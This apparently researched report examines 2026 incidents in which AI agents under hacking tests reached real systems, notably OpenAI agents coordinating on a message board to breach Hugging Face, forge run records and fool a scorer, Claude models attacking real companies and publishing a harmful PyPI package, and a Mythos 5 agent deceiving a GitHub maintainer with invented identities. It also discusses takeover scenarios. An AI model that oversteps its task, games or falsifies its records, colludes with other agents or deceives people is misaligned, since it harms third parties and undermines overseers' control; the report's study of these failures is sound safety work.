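# AI agent security incidents as warning shots for failures of control

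## What is a warning shot, and what counts as a failure of control?

In 2026 several AI developers and one government institute disclosed that AI models had reached other people's computer systems, mostly during safety tests. In the best-known case, models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models, reported cases of their own. The known damage was small, but many observers took the events as early signs of something worse. *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026), an analysis from the same week by the security company Rapid7, opens by comparing the break-in to a warning shot. Whether the comparison holds depends on what a warning shot is and on what went wrong.

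### Agents, sandboxes and hacking tests

An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools such as a command line or browser to finish a task. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, with no person approving each step. In a review of its own incidents, Anthropic (2026) reported that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Developers usually run agents inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from other systems. The isolation is seldom complete, because an agent needs software to work with. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, its sandboxes gave an agent a usable computer and controlled the network boundary separately. An internal service supplied software packages so that the agent did not need to contact the public internet. The security of such a sandbox depends on the few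 services the agent is allowed to reach.

Containment is the wider term and covers all the technical and organisational barriers that limit what an agent can reach: the sandbox, the passwords the agent holds, the monitoring software, and the staff who decide whether to halt a run.

Many of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must hack into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the usual form. The model receives a fictional scenario, learns that the flag is on another machine on the network, and has to break in by any method it can find. Designers add realistic detail to learn how the model would perform against a real network. That realism also makes a real company's server look much like part of the exercise if the agent encounters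 one.

Other tests use real software flaws. ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, according to an early account by the programmer Simon Willison (*OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, 2026).

Testers run these exercises with some of the usual safeguards switched off, mainly classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous activity in the public versions. With the filters on, a model that cannot carry out an attack would get the same score as one whose attack is blocked, and a developer needs to tell the two apart to decide how strong the filter must be. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute also gave agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it.

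A model still has some restraints when its filters are switched off. The Claude models in Anthropic's July disclosure, for example, still had their safety training. But switching off the filters means relying heavily on containment, and Anthropic accepts that the practice is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

### The idea of a warning shot

In ordinary speech someone fires a warning shot on purpose. The AI sense drops the intention. A warning shot is an event that does limited harm and reveals a danger of much greater harm early enough to act on. Four conditions have to hold:

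- The harm is limited. Otherwise the event is the disaster itself.
- The event reveals a mechanism that could do far more harm in other circumstances, for instance with a more capable agent or a more important target.
- People can understand it. With an agent, that usually means that investigators have logs, or the reasoning text the model wrote as it worked, and can reconstruct what happened.
- There is time to act before a worse version arrives.

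AI safety writers were using the phrase "warning shot" by 2020. Kokotajlo (2020) defined it that March in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. Under this definition, a warning shot is an event that makes a substantial fraction of governments, AI researchers and other relevant actors substantially more worried about existential risk from AI. Existential risk means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Kokotajlo set the threshold at changing the minds of more than half of those who were then sceptical.

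Kokotajlo also doubted that such events were likely. He argued that only a narrow range of ability separates an AI too weak to do frightening damage from one capable enough to succeed if it tried to seize power, and that an AI within that range would do better to wait. A commenter on the post disputed both the definition and the argument. They said COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for worse pandemics by Kokotajlo's standard, which suggests that the standard is too strict. They also said the range looks narrow only if the AI has to take over a country, since an AI would need much less ability to frighten people.

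The reply also predicted periodic, highly visible failures, which developers would gradually eliminate until the only ones left involved patience and concealment. Whether people took the earlier failures as a warning would then depend on how far they were willing to generalise from them. Other writers on these forums argued that small failures should precede large ones if abilities grow gradually, but that a sudden jump in abilities could lead to large failures without small ones first.

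The four conditions above don't depend on how people react to an event, so it makes sense to ask whether anyone heeded a given warning. If a warning shot were defined by its effect, an alarming event that everybody ignored could not be one, and nobody could identify a warning shot until people had reacted.

A near miss differs slightly from a warning shot. It is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, because of luck or a remaining barrier. The AISI incident probably qualifies, since an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and a human maintainer refused it. AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The Hugging Face break-in succeeded, so if it was a warning shot, that is because the damage was limited.

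### Three failures that the news runs together

A control failure occurs when an agent acts outside the limits its operators intended, regardless of which limits their software enforced, and they do not stop it in time. The agent does not need to have a hidden goal or want to escape.

Press reports have tended to call all such cases escapes. A typical example is Moon (2026), headlined *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, although according to the article's own summary, a testing partner's misconfiguration was to blame. At least three different things can happen at the operator's boundary.

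An **absent barrier** is one that the operators wrongly believe exists. Irregular, an outside company that runs hacking tests for several laboratories, had exercises that were supposed to be offline, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. Anthropic says Claude got out by "an open path". The company found the cases only when it went back through old test records. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) describes the same sort of mistake behind Google's case. Irregular denied that Meta's incident was a "sandbox escape", in a statement reproduced in Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*.

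In a **broken barrier** case, the agent defeats an existing barrier. OpenAI's agents did this in July, when they exploited a previously unknown flaw in the internal package service and reached the internet. Hugging Face noticed and announced the intrusion before OpenAI recognised its own agents as the source.

In cases of **misused access**, the operators grant access for one purpose and the agent uses it for another. AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and some of them used it to target real people. The institute's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic and shut down the runs within an hour of the alert. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) likewise distinguishes AISI's case from Anthropic's own, in which nobody had meant to provide internet access.

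Misused access also covers less dramatic cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The case of an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government health statistics site probably fits too. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed non-public files. According to *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026), the test run involved research into public spending on medicines, a task for which web access would be normal.

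The three failures are evidence of different things. A broken barrier shows what an agent can defeat. An absent barrier gives no evidence of that ability, though what the agent does once it is outside may still be revealing. Misused access is evidence about the agent's conduct and how clearly its operators stated the limits.

The labels also describe only the operator's side. In the Irregular cases, no barrier separated the agents from the internet, but the agents got past the defences of real companies.

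Some incidents are hard to classify. Weeks before OpenAI's agents broke out, they were leaving one another messages on the package service, using credentials that OpenAI had given them for another purpose, so they misused their access before they broke through a barrier. The incident involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is disputed. The American company Frontier Security reported that the model had found a gap in its test sandbox and gone online to look up answers; it attacked nothing. Frontier Security was using the default settings of an open-source testing tool that AISI publishes, though the Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) calls the sandbox a British government one. According to *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, AISI rejects the company's account and says that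 users must configure the tool for their own needs. If AISI is right, the model faced little of a barrier in the first place.

### Control failure and misuse

In misuse, the more familiar worry, a person directs an AI system to attack someone and it complies, whereas in a control failure the operator never wanted the attack. In April, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers were focusing too much on misuse and not enough on what a capable model does when it has a hard goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits. They also noted that the two can combine, since an unauthorised user might accidentally set off a loss of control.

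The same software can be involved in both deliberate attacks and failures of control. ARTEX is an AI framework for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) links it to intrusions by a China-linked group and to attacks on South Korean banks. In October, an ARTEX agent also took customer records from WorkOS, a software infrastructure company. WorkOS noticed an unusual volume of queries, closed off public access to the tool involved and announced a breach. A security researcher came forward only afterwards and said that the agent had left a test sandbox by accident. The case for calling this a control failure therefore depends heavily on the operator's account.

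Victims often won't know who intended an intrusion, because it looks much the same to them either way. Hugging Face reported an intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew that it came from a test.

### The incidents of 2026

Willison (2026) keeps a running list of what he calls accidental cyberattacks, and a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) describes the Meta case. The account below draws on both and on the developers' own disclosures. All dates are in 2026.

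| Incident | Event | Disclosure | Developer of the model | Type of failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, outside systems | January | 9 September | Anthropic | Absent barrier | Anthropic |
| Three Claude models, three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic | Absent barrier | Anthropic |
| Gemini, three companies | May | 18 September | Google | Absent barrier | Willison |
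| RubyGems | May | September | OpenAI | Unclear | Willison |
| Public wikis | From May | By 11 September | OpenAI | Misused access | Willison |
| Wikimedia sites | From May | By 7 October | OpenAI | Misused access | Willison |
| Medicare statistics site | June | 24 September | OpenAI | Probably misused access | Coker |
| Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 16 July (victim), 21 July (OpenAI) | OpenAI | Broken barrier | OpenAI, Willison |
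| AISI hacking test | 25–28 July | 4 August | Anthropic, OpenAI | Misused access | AISI, Anthropic |
| OpenAI model in an Irregular test | By late July | By 5 August | OpenAI | Absent barrier | Willison |
| Muse Spark 1.1, one organisation | By late July | 5 August | Meta | Absent barrier | Office of Senator Blunt Rochester |
| Kimi K3, test answers | By early August | By 7 August | Moonshot | Disputed | The Straits Times |
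| Web forms and restricted data | By October | 9 October | Anthropic | Mostly misused access | Anthropic |
| WorkOS | 25–30 October | 2 and 6 November | Not named | Unclear | Bot Mutiny |

The fourteen rows are not all independent evidence. All five cases of an absent barrier happened in Irregular's tests, and Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular regards the breaches at the four laboratories as a single issue. As evidence about containment, those five rows are closer to one mistake than to five. They are stronger evidence about how agents behave once a barrier is missing, because they involved several different models.

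Calling these events warning shots invites two inferences. The first is that if these agents caused little harm, more capable agents with wider access could cause a great deal. That follows only if the mechanism behind the incidents carries over to other settings and grows with ability, and it is unclear which mechanism the incidents revealed. Kokotajlo had in mind an AI that tries to gain power and fails, but Anthropic found no sign in its own cases of goals beyond the assigned exercise.

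The other inference is that laboratories and governments will fix what failed because they have seen the danger. Supporting it requires evidence about what organisations did after the incident, which details about the agents can't provide. Organisations might do nothing about a grave danger, or a laboratory might rebuild its defences out of fear after an incident that revealed very little.

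## What did OpenAI's agents do to Hugging Face?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle users' datasets, and copied private data and code. Hugging Face noticed the attack and shut the agents out by the end of 13 July. OpenAI took another week to recognise that the attack had come from its own test.

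Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was behind the attack. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and outside researchers published their own account the same day. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs events from about 1,300 records of individual runs and from the messages the agents sent one another. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

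### A message board in the package service

On 7 July OpenAI began a new round of ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Each agent had to retrieve its flag using only one specified flaw in its target program. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but they all fetched software from the same internal package service.

The separation between agents soon failed. Agents had been leaving notes on the service since May, and OpenAI had wiped the notes on 6 July when it rebuilt the service after an earlier compromise. Two days later, agents found a new place to leave text for one another, using only their permissions for installing software. Around 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its chain of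 thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it acts, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

Also on 8 July, the agents got past the barrier to the internet. According to OpenAI, they first reached a public web page shortly after midnight UTC, through the package service. By 9 July they were also running code in a sandbox that belonged to an unrelated customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, which gave them a more convenient connection. Modal confirmed that its own platform had not been compromised.

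### A universal cheat

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested that ExploitGym generated its flags by a rule that anyone could work out. Another agent then checked a computed flag against a real one, and they matched. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report, the whole discovery took under four hours. From then on, the agents on the board could produce the right answer to any task without hacking anything.

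The agents still did not treat the problem as solved. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a model would read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and Wijk and colleagues point out that an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the computed flag. Much of what followed, including most of the interest in Hugging Face, was an effort to fool the check that the agents expected.

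Agents that had already seen a computed flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the imagined examiner to find it in their records. One of these agents became the main early organiser. It had the same task as the agent that started the board but a much larger budget, and it took over that agent's notes on 9 July. It assigned other agents to replace the target programs with weaker versions, alter the records of runs, and interfere with the grading. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work that traced back to it.

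The agents also developed rules for working together. They could place a hold on shared equipment or veto one another's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent.

Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. Recruiters on the board looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One experiment could go ahead only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath". Another agent promised to take part, then tried to delay. A third urged it to keep its word, arguing that its score was already lost and the result would help hundreds of others.

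The agents achieved less than the scale of their effort suggests. They built weakened copies of the target programs but never got the test to load them. They learned the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Their most worrying success was finding a way to make the record of a run show one command when a different one had run. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in at least 96 records, or about 7%. Every case they found was a small and obvious test, though they could not rule out subtler ones.

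OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but the outside researchers found false entries in the records OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs. If they refer to the same logs, the agents had begun to corrupt the evidence people would later use to investigate them, even though their target was the automated scorer.

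### Into Hugging Face's production systems

The search for information about the scorer led to the attack. On 9 July the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing records of another model's attempts at a similar test. The agent asked on the board whether anyone had a login. The next day a second agent found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them.

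Those credentials gave access to ordinary user accounts. Early on 11 July, the second agent got beyond these accounts by uploading a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal internal files, including production credentials. Other agents did the same, and hundreds dropped their previous work to join in. By 16:07 UTC, an agent was running its own commands on a production worker. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to parts of several server clusters.

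Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, some only briefly. The total of about 700 attackers is an estimate because an AI classifier counted them.

OpenAI gave a longer list of what its agents took than Hugging Face could in the first week. The agents copied four private code repositories, a 731-megabyte file of private test material and rows from private datasets. They also collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and Hugging Face's internal messaging system, and put some of the private material on public Hugging Face pages. On 13 July they altered a private code repository and proposed merging the change, but the change was never released. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and verified that its published software was clean.

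Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. Its staff then reconstructed what happened from more than 17,000 events in the attacker's log. They first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the material because it looked like an attack. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights that they could run on their own machines.

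Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, before Hugging Face cut off the attack, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the outside researchers identified as the most important coordinators. The researchers do not know why, but they suspect that an external process ended the runs. The remaining agents kept going for another day, during which they took the code repositories. It is unknown how far the attack would have gone if all the agents had kept running.

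### The two models

In its first announcement, OpenAI blamed "a combination" of models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026), one was GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most powerful public model, and the other was an even more powerful unreleased model. According to the August reports, the unreleased model, which has no public name, drove the attack and accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. Sol accounted for the rest.

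OpenAI had trained the unreleased model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a small number of staff used it, for research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to Sol. The company stresses that it never intended to release this model, which is reassuring for customers. But Sol, which the public could already use, joined the attack after other agents had started it, while running with its hacking filters off. Its part was small but included serious acts. One Sol agent repeated the attack that ran code on a production worker, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

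### How OpenAI found out, and what else had happened

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about odd activity around the package service led OpenAI's staff to the ExploitGym runs. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the break-in, which Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls his favourite detail. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July but, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), first described the message board on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security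 conference.

The alert on 19 July came from a separate compromise of OpenAI's own research cluster, the machines on which the company runs its experiments, and had no direct connection to Hugging Face. Starting on 9 July, agents had tried to plant a doctored copy of a test program in the package service so that OpenAI's systems would run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any of them ran it. On 13 July agents gained administrator credentials for the service. On 19 July they broke out of the service onto the machine that hosted it and took administrator control of the cluster.

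The agents then read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and may have exposed a small part of the internal system to the internet. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, three minutes after an agent captured a flag by solving its task. During the clean-up, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. According to OpenAI, the incident did not affect customer data.

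A third model took part in this episode, another internal one from the same family as Astra, which was then OpenAI's next planned release. In a separate test run, its agents found signing keys and code that earlier agents, built on a different model, had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone, human or AI, planned this. Even so, this transfer of access between agents makes the internal compromise at least as important as the better-known attack for judging what such agents could do inside an AI company.

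### Agents that held back

Very few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out. Another gained the ability to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to use it, but continued the attack by other means. A third found a working email account in the hijacked sandbox and considered asking the owner of a restricted dataset for access. It put the idea to the board first. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the third agent obeyed.

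The same agent that vetoed a polite email had found the stolen logins and first got Hugging Face's servers to reveal their files. The agents evidently observed some ethical limits, but only on narrow points and not on whether to attack at all. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

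No agent alerted a human. The researchers searched all their records and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not part of their task or saw no way to do it, and none of them looked for one. Others posted their concerns on the message board, as if that were the right place to report them.

### What the agents were after

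According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the test's solutions. The outside researchers emphasize the scorer more. They had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive it found. They did not have time to check the results closely.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
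| Task solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

On these figures, both explanations are partly right, since most agents had both motives. In the same analysis, the single main motive was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The scorer explanation also fits the sequence of events better, because by the time of the attack the agents could already compute any flag and had little use for an answer key.

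The agents were reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend. Their instructions were to use one particular flaw, but they pursued whatever they expected to produce a pass. Nothing in the published reasoning shows an agent seeking freedom or power for its own sake. When agents tampered with records, their stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer. They often worked around automated security checks, but clear attempts to deceive people were rare and fairly weak, such as attaching an innocuous description to a malicious code change.

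A wish to pass the test explains only part of the agents' behavior. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and some ended their own runs to help others. Scores still explain some of this, because a "poisoned" agent believed that it had nothing left to lose. "Our own utility maybe already near zero", one wrote, before agreeing to end its run. But that agent still had a very large budget, and others described their help as altruistic. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and the habit may have carried over to an unofficial one. The agents' behavior may also reflect something more like loyalty to other agents. It is unclear from the incident which explanation is right, partly because OpenAI locked the main model away afterwards and the outside researchers could not run it again under other conditions.

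The incident therefore gives no good evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own. But an agent that only wants a good score can still be dangerous. Trying to pass a test was enough to lead these agents to steal credentials, take control of other people's machines and tamper with records. The absence of worse behaviour also doesn't show that they would have refused it, and the researchers could not examine that question under their agreement with OpenAI.

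### How serious was it?

OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as misaligned, meaning at odds with what their developers intended, but says it occurred in "an outlier scenario". It says three unusual things coincided: some of the test's tasks were impossible, the models kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. The models also ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, agents working on ExploitGym with the instructions and software of a public OpenAI product were more than a hundred times less likely to compromise outside systems.

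The same document is much less reassuring about security in general. In it, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and tells other organisations to expect deliberate, more sophisticated attacks. OpenAI therefore treats the agents' motives as exceptional but their abilities as a sign of future attacks.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the outside investigation, reached a far more alarming judgement. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her rough, personal sense of the distance covered since the publicly known reward hacks of six months earlier, not a probability. In those earlier hacks, a single agent typically edited the tests it had to pass or opened an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents ran joint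 research projects that outlived individual runs, to undermine the scoring and cover their tracks.

Cotra had at first expected a much smaller incident, in which a few agents had broken out separately to find answer keys, and she had taken press reports of "notes" between agents to be garbled. She argues that the scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness of agents' behaviour had increased greatly in half a year. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to maintain a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, which she calls a rogue deployment. They could then recruit newer models and disable the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could come to control the development of later models. By that stage governments and armies might depend on those models, and the agents could seize power through them.

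She concedes that the July agents made little effort to hide or plan far ahead. But she thinks they could easily have done both if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer, so she doubts that the next warning will be as clear.

One reader of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum listed possible routes to a takeover, from biological weapons to a robot coup, and thought most of them would be out of reach within six months. Another replied that Cotra's six months applied only to the first step, the ability to establish a rogue deployment, and her expanded text supports this reading. A third questioned the language of rogue agency, suggesting that a system trying very hard to finish a task may find communication and concealment useful without having any other goal. Cotra's route doesn't obviously require another goal at the start, but it does require agents to keep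 up a project for months and through changes of model, and the goal of passing one test gives them little reason to do that.

The word "outlier" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own findings. Although the full combination of circumstances may have been rare, the individual circumstances were not. Agents had been building unofficial message boards since May, and Wijk and colleagues note that similar boards had turned up in incidents with other companies' agents. The hundredfold improvement matters to customers but much less to Cotra's scenario, which begins inside the company, where research models were running without those protections. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

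Another objection to Cotra's "more than 50%" is that it assumes the later steps toward a takeover resemble the earlier ones, when the hardest step may be different in kind. The July agents coordinated well, but they left tens of thousands of readable messages, spent days on a check that did not exist, and lost their access to Hugging Face within about two days of breaking in. They hardly tried to stay hidden from people looking for them, so the incident is weak evidence of whether they can. The compromise of OpenAI's own cluster supports her view better, because access passed from one set of agents to another there before staff shut it down. Cotra expects agents to be capable of a lasting rogue deployment by about the end of February 2027.

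## What other incidents have been disclosed?

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Over the next three months, Anthropic, AISI, Google, Meta and OpenAI disclosed more incidents, ranging from break-ins at real companies to a false tip on a police website.

### Claude in Irregular's tests

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. In August it found a fourth in a group of test records that the original search had missed. It came across these records while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR. The four incidents involved seven runs, each in an exercise that Irregular had built.

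In each exercise, the prompt falsely told Claude that it had no internet access. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

The earliest incident, in January, began when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own exercise by giving the target machine a network address that clashed with another machine's. This made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model recognised this and tried to abort, but the abort command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it explored the network, found a machine belonging to an outside party and mistook it for part of the exercise. It gained administrator access using a password stored on that machine. It then collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make it easier to enter, and read one person's personal information.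 The run ended when the model used up its budget.

Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to stop. The attempts count in its favour, but an agent that cannot quit can still run harmless commands until its budget runs out, and this one broke into a stranger's computer instead. The model's reasoning mentions at only one point that the machines might be unrelated to the exercise.

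Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. Its task was to find the name of a particular user of a chat application run by a fictional company, whose name was almost the same as a real company's. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without success. It then widened its search and found the real company's live application. Within about 150 more actions, it had downloaded every user's email address, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account. Its reasoning described the application as having 433 real users. The attack ended when the company's server stopped responding.

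In three other runs of the same exercise, the model attacked the same company. In all four runs, it worked out that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. It also found accounts in the system that looked like leftovers from an earlier hacking exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents created those accounts.

Anthropic's July disclosure described stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. Its September assessment added the deleted account and the chat histories. Anthropic published the July disclosure within a week of finding the incidents, which probably explains the omissions, but they are still a reason to treat any developer's first description of the damage as a minimum.

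Claude Mythos 5 made the greatest effort. A document in its exercise suggested that someone at the fictional target company regularly installed a certain Python package. The model decided to publish a harmful package under that name on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. It settled on this plan within its first 70 actions, then took more than 1,300 to carry it out because it needed an account. It wanted an email address to open the account and a phone number to get the email address. It searched for cryptocurrency to pay for the number and tried to use credentials for payment services. It eventually registered without a phone number.

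Early in the run, the model noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. It did not recognise the real organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged them.

The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to get into that company's live database. The run timed out while Claude was preparing another package. The database break-in was real harm, and the publication was also a near miss because ordinary developers could have installed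 the package during the same hour.

The remaining incident involved an internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5. The model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and produced about 50,000 tokens of reasoning, enough text for a short book, about whether the internet was real. It found the evidence mixed because the security certificates were genuine but some replies came back implausibly fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet.

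The model then scanned roughly 9,000 targets, concluded that some nearby machines were meant for other contestants, and broke into them. It downloaded files, got into cloud accounts and installed a remote-control script. It stopped more than 400 actions after the first of these break-ins, when it recognised the name of a real company and declared the company out of scope.

This was the only one of the four incidents in which the model decided to stop the attack. In July Anthropic presented it as a hopeful sign, because the model was the newest of the three then known to be involved. But the stop may have been luck, since the model backed off in only 5.5% of cases when Anthropic later reran it from the same moment. No person stopped any of the seven runs. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew at the time that the agents were online, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached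 by 30 July had not noticed anything.

After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that an automatic filter picked out. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". In a narrower check of recent tests, Anthropic found that models had exploited various mistakes in its sandbox setup, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

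Anthropic has published a transcript of the Mythos 5 run. It said in July that it could not yet release the other transcripts without exposing the affected organisations, which it has not named. Outsiders can therefore check its reading of one incident in some detail but must rely on its excerpts and statistics for the other three. Anthropic's September assessment also examined the January incident much less closely than the rest.

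### Agents that deceived people

AISI was comparing a new cyber range (a simulated network for hacking exercises) with one it already used. It tested seven models in 122 runs across the two ranges and deliberately gave the agents internet access. In ten of those runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
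|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

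It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code, and it tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might pick them up. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them.

None of the serious attempts worked. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, although it says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. AISI told GitHub, which helped remove what the agents had left behind and confirmed that they had broken its terms of service.

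AISI had never before seen AI systems deceive people so clearly in the real world without a specific prompt to do so. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI calls the Mythos 5 sequence, in its technical report, its clearest example of sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person. It says "potentially" because the evidence is mixed and it can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

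Even so, Anthropic's reassuring findings describe seven particular runs and can't be taken to show what Mythos 5 tends to do. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence in its own four incidents, one of which involved Mythos 5, but the same model tried to cover its tracks in AISI's test. Opportunity may explain some of the difference, since PyPI accepts packages automatically, whereas the agent on GitHub had to get past a human reviewer.

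On 21 August, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that AISI had published its exact prompt, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had done for its own incidents. After reading it, he thought the models had broken no rules and had found loopholes, like a genie granting a wish too literally. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI acknowledges in its technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

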